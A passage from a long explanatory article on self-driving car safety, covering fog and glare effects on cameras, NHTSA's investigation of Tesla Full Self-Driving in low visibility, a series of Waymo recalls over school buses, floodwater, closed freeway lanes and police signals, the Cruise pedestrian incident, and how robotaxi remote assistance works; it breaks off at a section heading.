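Darkness alone explains part of the poor result. With the dummy in black and no road lighting, the Honda did not slow on low beams and the Mazda slowed by less than a third, according to Collision Repair Mag. Both slowed substantially on high beams and did much better at 20 lux. The strips are more worrying because the cars did not react even though extra light reached the camera. Perhaps the bright lines broke up the outline of the body, or the training data contained too few people dressed this way. Koopman's team had found a similar gap with yellow clothing years earlier. The institute could not tell from its test which explanation was right.

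The Subaru Forester hit the dummy only once, when it wore reflective strips at 10 lux, and after slowing by more than 80%, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*. Subaru's system uses two cameras, while Honda's and Mazda's combine a camera with radar, so the weakness is not inherent in cameras and adding radar does not necessarily fix it. Three models are a small sample, and none of them was driving itself. Still, road workers and police officers wear these strips, often at scenes where driving systems already have trouble.

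### What fog and glare do to a picture

Fog scatters light out of the path between an object and the camera, and adds grey light from elsewhere. The contrast of an object therefore falls exponentially with its distance:

*C* = *C*₀*e*^(−*βz*)

In fog, a vehicle's contrast at distance *z* is *C*₀*e*^(−*βz*), where *C*₀ is its contrast close up and *β* depends on the density of the fog. If visibility is 100 metres, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its close-up value, a vehicle 30 metres away keeps about 41% of its contrast and one 60 metres away keeps about 17%. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop. A half-second delay before braking increases this to 79 metres, a distance at which only about 9% of the contrast remains. If a human has to take over and needs 1.5 seconds to start braking, the total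 is 109 metres, beyond the visible range.

The safe response to thickening fog is to slow down before it hides the vehicles ahead. This is hard to judge from a camera image because the road just in front of the car, which fills much of the picture, stays fairly clear. Lane lines 15 metres away can look normal while a stopped lorry 90 metres away has almost vanished. Airborne dust scatters light in a similar way and can arrive more suddenly.

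When the sun is low, its light scatters in the windscreen and the camera lens and adds stray light across the image. If this stray light is nine times as bright as the road, the contrast between the road and a car on it drops to a tenth of its normal value. Parts of the image sensor can also reach their maximum reading, so that all brighter details are recorded as the same white and later processing cannot recover them. Glare affects human drivers too, but they usually notice it and can lower a visor or slow down.

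### The investigation of 3.2 million Teslas

NHTSA began a second investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog or dust. In the worst, on 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility.

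On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), usually the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. In a new document with the same title, NHTSA (2026) estimated that 3,203,754 vehicles were affected and counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It was also reviewing six more recent incidents.

The definition of the defect had also narrowed to what Tesla calls degradation detection, the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla developed it when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in each of which Full Self-Driving had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

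The figure of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars may understate the risk in fog and glare. The 3.2 million includes every car that has the feature, however rarely its owner uses it in those conditions. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate per mile driven in fog or glare, so the case can't show whether the system does worse there than human drivers do. It is stronger evidence that the warnings fail, because a warning that comes just before impact is useless whatever the crash rate.

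### Why did the warnings come too late?

Tesla has not published how its degradation detection works, but some of the design can be inferred from the 24 questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. NHTSA asks about an older component, Legacy Vision Failsafe, and a newer one, Vision Failsafe Ranker. For both, it asks about training images of fog, glare and dust, and about the "classification threshold" that triggers the failsafe. The software apparently scores the camera picture for poor visibility and triggers the failsafe when the score passes a set level.

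Setting the threshold for a poor-visibility warning involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. If visibility were dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software detected 95% of those minutes but also raised a false alarm in 1% of the good ones, it would give about ten false warnings for each genuine one. Drivers would soon ignore the warnings, and a car that braked at each one would be a hazard to the traffic behind it. A stricter threshold prevents most false alarms, but it also delays or suppresses genuine warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla which changes it made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases.

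A camera-only system also has to estimate how clear its view is from the same images that fog or glare has degraded. A hazy road can look almost the same whether it is empty or the haze is hiding a car. A radar echo would reveal the hidden car.

Delays add up because the software must recognise the poor conditions, decide what to do and alert the driver, who must then look up, understand the scene and brake. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres during each second of delay. NHTSA asked Tesla how long each of the software's steps takes, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The new alert would be easier to miss, though Tesla may have had a reason it has not made public, such as too many false alarms.

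### What has Tesla replied?

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That wording does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests no benefit in the other six.

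Tesla made a more ambitious claim on a call with investors in April 2025. According to NHTSA, the company said that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The term seems to mean that the neural network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a picture processed for human viewing. This could recover detail that the processing had thrown away, but not light that fog had scattered before it reached the lens, or detail in parts of the sensor that had already hit their maximum. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

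In the same letter, NHTSA asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency says it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Fred Lambert writes that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's analysis of situations that radar detects and cameras miss. He may be right, but he was relying on the title alone, and an engineer could give the same title to a proposal that later tests contradicted.

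NHTSA also quoted 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implied more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that Full Self-Driving "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video about the system's reported struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Such statements give drivers little reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

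Tesla's 24 replies were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time for eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The delayed replies include the answers about photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. Tesla said only that it needed more time to locate and compile the material.

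Much of what Tesla told NHTSA may never become public. Tesla requested confidentiality for marked parts of its first reply in December 2024, and a reply it gave in mid-2025 has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). As of December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or of NHTSA closing the case, so it was apparently still open.

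### Waymo's case for three kinds of sensor

Waymo's cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that the three types of sensor complement each other and that each can compensate when another fails.

A backup sensor is less useful if it fails at the same time as the main one. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in a thousand, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same object only once in a million. But if half of the camera's misses happen in dense fog that also blocks the lidar, both will miss about one object in 2,000. Radar is a better backup in fog, because fog hardly affects it.

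In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. The best entrant, Sandstorm, had cameras, lidar and radar but got only 7.4 miles, which shows that carrying three kinds of sensor is not enough. A year later a Stanford car called Stanley completed a 132-mile course. Miller attributes the difference to the way Stanley combined its sensors into one consistent model, although much else had changed in that year. When dust obscured the camera and lidar, radar could still register metal obstacles.

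Waymo says that more than 200 million driverless miles have made the answer "clear" for its own cars. Those miles test the whole system, including detailed maps, tight operating limits and remote assistance, so they don't show how much lidar or radar contributes. Removing a sensor and measuring the effect would give better evidence. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had found visibility far better with all three sensor types than with one or more removed. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* gives no figures, and points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo.

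### Tesla's case for cameras alone

At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, argued that people drive with their eyes, that everything on the road is designed for vision, and that lidar gives developers a false sense of progress. Cameras were also far cheaper. Miller estimates that a Waymo car at the time may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, compared with about $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. Because its equipment cost so little, Tesla could put cameras in every car it sold and collect data from all of them.

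The price argument has weakened. Miller cites projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, might add only $2,000 to $3,000 to a car by 2030. The comparison with human eyes was never very strong, because people also hear and feel the road, their eyes adapt to darkness better than cameras do, and they still crash in fog. According to Yeniçağ, Musk himself said in October 2026 that low-contrast animals, especially small dark ones on grey asphalt, were the biggest obstacle in night driving.

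Musk's technical objection to radar deserves more attention. He wrote in a post, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of signal to noise. In theory an additional sensor should never make things worse. If two independent, unbiased estimates of a distance have typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the best weighted average has an error *σ* given by

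1/*σ*² = 1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²

which is always smaller than either error alone. With a camera error of 6 metres and a radar error of 1 metre, the combined error is slightly under 1 metre.

The formula holds only if the software has an accurate estimate of each sensor's reliability at that moment and correctly determines whether both have measured the same object. Suppose the radar detects something stationary 60 metres ahead while the camera shows an open road under a bridge. A car that relies on the radar may brake hard for the bridge, but one that always relies on the camera gains nothing from the radar when the camera picture is wrong. Musk is therefore right that a poor radar, badly combined with good cameras, can make a car worse, but his argument applies to a particular radar and the software of the time. He conceded to Lambert in private messages that "vision with high-resolution radar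 would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did, and Electrek reports that Musk did not respond to that point.

Older Tesla crashes are weak evidence for either side of the debate over driving by cameras alone. Miller cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white lorries, as evidence against camera-only driving, but Tesla still fitted radar at the time. The crashes are better evidence that basic radar, as Tesla then combined it with cameras, could miss a lorry across the road. Miller also writes that Tesla quietly brought back a better radar in late 2023. Some cars may contain one, but NHTSA stated in 2026 that Full Self-Driving relies only on cameras.

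Tesla's main published evidence is its crash record. Tesla reports one major collision, meaning one in which an airbag deployed, per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, compared with an estimated US average of one per 699,000 miles. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) suggests that a fairer baseline is Teslas that people drive themselves with automatic braking available, which have a major collision about once every 2.1 million miles. That reduces the advantage from about seven times to about two and a half. This comparison still includes a human who can take over when the cameras fail, and it doesn't separate clear days from foggy ones.

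Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, has tried to avoid conflicts between sensors. On its robotaxi platform, one subsystem drives with cameras and another with lidar and radar, and the company intends each to drive safely without the other. Their outputs can still conflict, but engineers can test the subsystems separately, which makes it easier to find out how often both fail together.

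A direct test of the dispute would be to drive the same car on the same foggy road several times, with different sensors switched off. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published such a test. NHTSA came closest to requesting the necessary data from Tesla in its July letter, when it asked for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla did not ask for extra time to answer that question.

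## What do driverless fleets still get wrong?

Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, yet in 2025 and 2026 they drove past stopped school buses, into a flooded road and between traffic cones into closed lanes. In some cases the software never registered something important. In others it detected the bus or the water but responded wrongly. Better sensors can reduce missed detections, but they do little when the car has already detected the hazard.

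Much of the evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers must file with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. Recalled driverless cars seldom need to go to a garage. Waymo owns its cars, so it can update their software remotely or stop sending them to certain places, sometimes before it files the report. The reports contain details that outsiders would struggle to get elsewhere, but they are the company's own account of what went wrong.

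### Why did cars stop for a school bus and then drive on?

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. According to an NHTSA letter to Waymo, the car came from a side street on the right of the bus and crossed in front of it, although a second arm at the front of the bus was also out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports.

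Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December for 3,067 cars. Its software is designed to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

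In this account, the car detected the bus and at first responded correctly. Then a rule for letting buses through overrode the rule for staying put while children might be crossing. Both rules make sense, and Waymo says the conflict did not cause this behavior until the new release changed a different part of the software.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, had suggested that a flawed update could be responsible. Waymo did not directly address that possibility, but its director of safety research said that every major update undergoes rigorous testing (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). The recall report supports Cummings. Waymo's tests did not catch this interaction before the release reached the public.

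The first known case came on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had folded back. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses this way more often, and they traced the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected car so that staying stopped for the bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

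Waymo also argued that the danger was limited because a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid people. That is true for a child in plain view, but a child walking out from in front of a bus may be hidden until the last moment, which is a good reason to make traffic wait. In one Austin case, according to The Robot Report, a Waymo car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

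### Why didn't the fix and extra training end the problem?

Waymo said it believed that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses after its November update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It refused to suspend service in school districts.

By 24 November 2025, cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars, five of them after Waymo assured the district that updates would solve the problem. That day, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. One of the January cases had a different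 cause. The NTSB found that the car stopped for the bus and a remote assistant then gave it a wrong answer.

The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses, Wired reported in March 2026. The attempt failed, and for months the cars had trouble learning to stop, according to *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School*, Briefly's summary of the article. On 25 March another Waymo car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding.

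Koopman cites the Austin attempt as a sign that training on an edge case may fail to fix it. He speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, because it makes it hard to tell which new examples will remove an unwanted behaviour. That explanation only partly fits Waymo, which keeps perception and planning separate. A simpler possibility is that the training addressed the wrong fault. More recordings of buses would help if the cars had trouble recognising buses or their signals, but according to Waymo, the cars recognised the bus and then prioritised the wrong rule.

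Several faults may also have caused the passings. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passings since May 2025. If any of those happened before September, the August release cannot have caused them.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the company's recall remedy for school bus safety violations had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the recall update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

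This is strong evidence that the update did not eliminate the passings, but it doesn't show that the update was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since then includes roughly eight months of school and a growing fleet. If there had been 20 passings in the two months before the update and 30 in the eight months after it, most would have come later even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to fewer than four. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA marked Waymo's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

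### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo described the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

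Detecting water is much easier than measuring its depth. Cameras and lidar register the surface, or reflections from it, and a brown sheet of water may be five centimetres deep or fifty. The software therefore has to act on a probability. If *p* is the chance that the water is too deep, *L* is the harm from driving into deep water and *c* is the harm from stopping needlessly, the car should stop when

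*pL* > *c*

If driving into deep water is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *p* is above 0.5%. On a fast road, a needless stop is more dangerous because another driver may hit the car from behind, so *c* is larger and the car should stop only at a higher *p*. This may be why the defect affected faster roads, although Waymo has not published how its software makes the choice. Slowing down is the right response only to shallow water, because a slow car can still float or stall in deep water.

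On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls so that cars would avoid fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This did not correct the cars' judgement of floodwater. NHTSA replied that the company had not described a remedy and would have to submit an amended report. Waymo said it was developing a remedy. The restrictions make sense because they keep cars away from water they might misjudge, but they depend on someone anticipating the flood.

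Self-driving cars and humans both drive into flood water, although Zipper had listed this among the mistakes humans would not make. But a person can watch how far the water comes up the wheels of the car in front, or turn around because the road looks wrong.

### Why do closed freeway lanes keep attracting the cars?

Waymo's June recall addressed incidents in which six cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, one in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. None of the cars recognised the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received and responded to information about closures.

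On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The company does not say what those hazards were.

The "and/or" may accurately describe how such software works. Many planners give each possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest one. Suppose a hazard ahead in the car's lane has a 2% chance of causing a collision, and the planner assigns a collision a penalty of 100. Staying in the lane then has an expected penalty of 2. The next lane is empty, and the penalty for entering a construction zone is 10. If perception estimates only a 15% chance that the next lane is closed, moving over has an expected penalty of 1.5, and the car drives between the cones. The car would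 stay in its lane if perception raised that estimate to 90%, which would make the expected penalty for moving 9, or if engineers kept the estimate at 15% but raised the construction-zone penalty to 100. Either change prevents the error, so whether to call it a perception error or a planning error is partly a matter of taste.

This kind of planner is also especially prone to choosing closed lanes, because they are often straight, well paved and free of moving traffic. Apart from the cones, a closed lane may look like the safest part of the freeway.

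Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be in one. It also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. The company resumed freeway service on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

Despite the remedy, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a construction zone on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety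 Recalls On The Same Day*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries. Its freeway rides were suspended, and it was still working on a software fix.

Waymo attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances. That is hard to accept as an excuse, at least for a fleet of this size, because there were eleven entries in 40 days. Freeway construction is routine, and the company had already recalled its cars for a very similar problem in June.

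The incidents also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until the company intervenes, whereas human drivers differ in skill and attention, so a confusing row of cones will mislead only some of them. Seven incidents in a day may therefore come from a single fault. The repetition makes the fault easier to find and correct, but several cars may endanger the same road crew before the company fixes it.

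### The police officer who disappeared from view

Waymo filed a second recall, 26E087, on 19 November after a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction ahead looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault.

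The car detected the officer and recognised the signal to stop, but its software dropped the order when a passing lorry hid the officer from view. An officer's order to stop remains in force until the officer cancels it. A human driver would probably have waited, knowing that the officer was still standing behind the lorry.

Ningfei Wang's tests of disguised signs found that some commercial systems keep a traffic sign in memory after they lose sight of it. Orders from a person are harder to store because people move. If an officer tells a car to stop and then leaves while a bus blocks the view, a car that keeps obeying the order could wait at an open junction indefinitely. The software needs to tell whether the officer is temporarily hidden or has left, or else ask for help. Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

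### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary* gives the NTSB's account, based on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing southbound at a stop sign. The child got out of the last one, went round its front and quickly crossed the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo was driving north at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

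Waymo said in its defence, as quoted by School Bus Fleet, that the child had suddenly entered the road from behind an SUV. The NTSB's preliminary facts are consistent with that account. No sensor on the car could have detected her through the SUV, and the car braked.

The harder issue is whether 17 mph was slow enough. At that speed, a car that starts braking a quarter of a second after a child appears, and slows by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 6 metres to stop. At 10 mph it needs about 2.5 metres. The child had also crossed most of the car's path when the car hit her, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her. Many careful drivers slow down beside a queue of cars near a school because a child may step out, but many others would have been going at least as fast as the Waymo.

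If the car was at fault, it was for failing to anticipate a child it could not yet detect. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January and the NTSB is also investigating, but neither has announced a finding of fault. The collision weakens Waymo's assurance that its cars could avoid people while driving past a school bus, because a bus can hide a child even more completely than an SUV can.

### What happened under the Cruise car?

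The worst known case involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then drove about 20 feet to the kerb with the victim pinned underneath. The victim survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the incident, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

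Pulling over is usually a good response to a collision or a fault, as it was for the Waymo taxi in the San Francisco fog, but it was a terrible one for the Cruise car with a person underneath it. Zipper's account does not establish whether the Cruise software failed to register the person or registered them but did not use the information. He thinks a human driver would probably have kept the car still. A driver who has just felt a bump and heard a scream can tell that moving the car is dangerous without seeing the person.

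### Would perfect perception be enough?

The cars recognised the school buses, the water and the officer's signal but responded wrongly, so the recalls suggest that better cameras would have made little difference in those cases. The clearest failure of perception was in Phoenix, where the cars missed ramp signs.

A simulation experiment supports the view that judgement is a problem in its own right. Ghosh and colleagues tested five planners in construction zones, using 2,201 of the scenes they had reconstructed from dashcam videos. They gave each planner the objects and road layout directly, so the planners did not have to find anything in a camera image. The simulator scored the planners' driving from 0 to 100, and the routes that human drivers had taken all scored above 90.

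In tests where other traffic replayed its recorded movements, three planners that relied on learning alone scored between 18 and 33, one based on hand-written rules scored 53, and one that combined learning with rules scored 57.5. All five had trouble making the lane changes that the temporary layouts required.

The combined planner left the permitted lanes in 17.8% of the scenes, but in only 1.2% when the researchers counted every lane on the map as permitted. Most of its lane errors therefore took it into mapped lanes that the human driver had not used, much as Waymo's cars drove into freeway lanes that were closed.

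The researchers had trained the planners on ordinary driving, and none of the planners was Waymo's. The test also treated the human driver's route as correct, so a planner could lose points for using a different open lane. Still, poor vision doesn't easily explain the low scores. The scores fit the recall reports and suggest that a company could spend a lot on better sensors without solving its problem with construction zones.

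Perception errors can be hard to distinguish from planning errors. A car can identify twelve cones correctly without recognizing that together they close a lane. One engineer might call that a perception error and another a planning error. Koopman's example of a road worker with a stop sign is hard to classify in the same way.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity transport research centre, told Zipper that in "like 95%" of cases where a self-driving car crashes or a human has to take over, the situation is routine for people. His figure sounds like a rough estimate, but the recalls give it some support, since most drivers have dealt with a school bus, a row of cones or a police officer at a junction.

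### How many failures go unrecorded?

The 24 illegal passings in Austin are hard to interpret without knowing how often Waymo cars stopped properly. If the cars met 100 stopped school buses on each of about 90 school days, they failed roughly once in 375 encounters, but if they met 1,000 a day, the rate falls to about once in 3,750. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the report does not give that rate or Waymo's own.

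The number of recorded failures also depends on who is looking for them. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the district reports violations to the police. A city without such cameras could have just as many passings and no record of them. Even where there are records, the counts differ. Waymo reported 12 citations in its December recall, while Austin alone had documented 19 passings by then. Waymo's own monitoring found the first case the company identified, which led to no citation.

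Cameras usually don't record every car that enters a closed freeway lane, so if a robotaxi drives through one without hitting anyone, the only complete record may be in the company's own data. Failures that harm nobody are therefore the most likely to be missing from public records, although they could give early warning of a serious crash.

Waymo has the largest driverless fleet in the United States and publishes more data than Tesla or Zoox, so outsiders have more to examine. Its long list of recalls is therefore not evidence that its cars drive worse than its competitors'. Joseph Young, a spokesman for IIHS, told Zipper in January 2026 that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxi service "to draw any conclusions". Tesla's driverless fleet has grown since then, but that helps outsiders judge its safety only if the company also reports how far the cars drive and what goes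 wrong.

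## Can remote human helpers cover what the software cannot handle?

A driverless car in a confusing situation can send a request for help to a person over a data link. Koopman describes this arrangement as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and thinks robotaxis aren't currently viable without remote help except within very tight operating limits. The companies say their software does all the driving and the helpers only advise it. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works, and their replies are the most detailed public account so far.

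### What happens when a car asks for help?

When a Motional robotaxi is blocked at a busy pick-up area, it stops and sends a helper its plan and details of the scene. The helper approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the queue. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects no danger.

Waymo's helpers get live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of the sensor data, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. Zoox's helpers can also hear audio from the car's microphones and see what the car is about to do. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left a mess, but others are urgent. After a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, a helper in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

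The delay includes both the signal's travel time and the time the helper needs to look and decide. At Waymo, a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between the car and a helper in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for a helper in the Philippines. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but Koopman warns that a helper may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene.

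In the meantime, the software keeps control of the car. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a helper answers, and can reject a helper's advice. In one case, a Waymo car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into that route. If nobody answers, the vehicle should bring itself to a safe state. An Aurora truck, for example, would pull off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

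### Which companies let a helper drive?

Transmission delays are much more dangerous when a remote helper drives the car over the data link than when the helper only gives advice and the software steers and brakes. If the signal takes 150 milliseconds each way, a remote driver's command reaches the car at least 0.3 seconds after the scene it responds to, not counting the driver's reaction time. In 0.3 seconds, the car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost 9 metres at 65 mph.

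Of the seven companies, only Tesla said its helpers drive cars on public roads. They may take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's helpers have a tool that can move a stopped car at 2 mph from a fast lane onto the shoulder, but Waymo said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

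The delays in this table come from the companies' letters and from their later replies to Markey's staff.

| Company | Can a helper drive the car? | Where the helpers work | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
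| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Only with the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No federal standard limits the delay for remote advice. A delay that short matters little to a car waiting at the kerb for an answer, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to which service is safest.

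### How often do the cars ask?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo considers the figure a trade secret, though it says requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but not that they request help less often overall.

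Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the helpers were in the Philippines.

These numbers give a rough upper limit on how many requests the helpers can answer. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. With 70 helpers on duty at all times, that is 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour of a helper's time covered about 340 miles. If every request took a minute and the helpers never paused, they could answer one request for about every six miles driven. At ten seconds per request, they could answer more than one per mile.

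The website Human Progress argues that the staffing ratio refutes the idea of "remote-controlled cars", and it is right that 70 people cannot be steering 3,000 vehicles. But at that ratio, a car could still need help several times on a single ride.

### What has to go right?

Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if it meets four conditions:

- The car detects that it needs help.
- The helper understands the scene, including relevant events before the request.
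- The helper has enough time and authority to solve the problem.
- Training, monitoring and other safeguards keep dangerous mistakes by helpers rare, because the car may be unable to correct them.

Adding remote staff doesn't make a car request help when it needs it. The Waymo cars that drove past freeway closure signs in April 2026 had not recognised the signs, so the signs didn't trigger a request. Koopman thinks developers are still far from building cars that reliably detect their own uncertainty.

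A helper who joins late can also miss something important, such as a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile back, or a person lying under the car, as in the Cruise crash. Recorded video helps, but watching it takes time.

### The wrong answer in Austin

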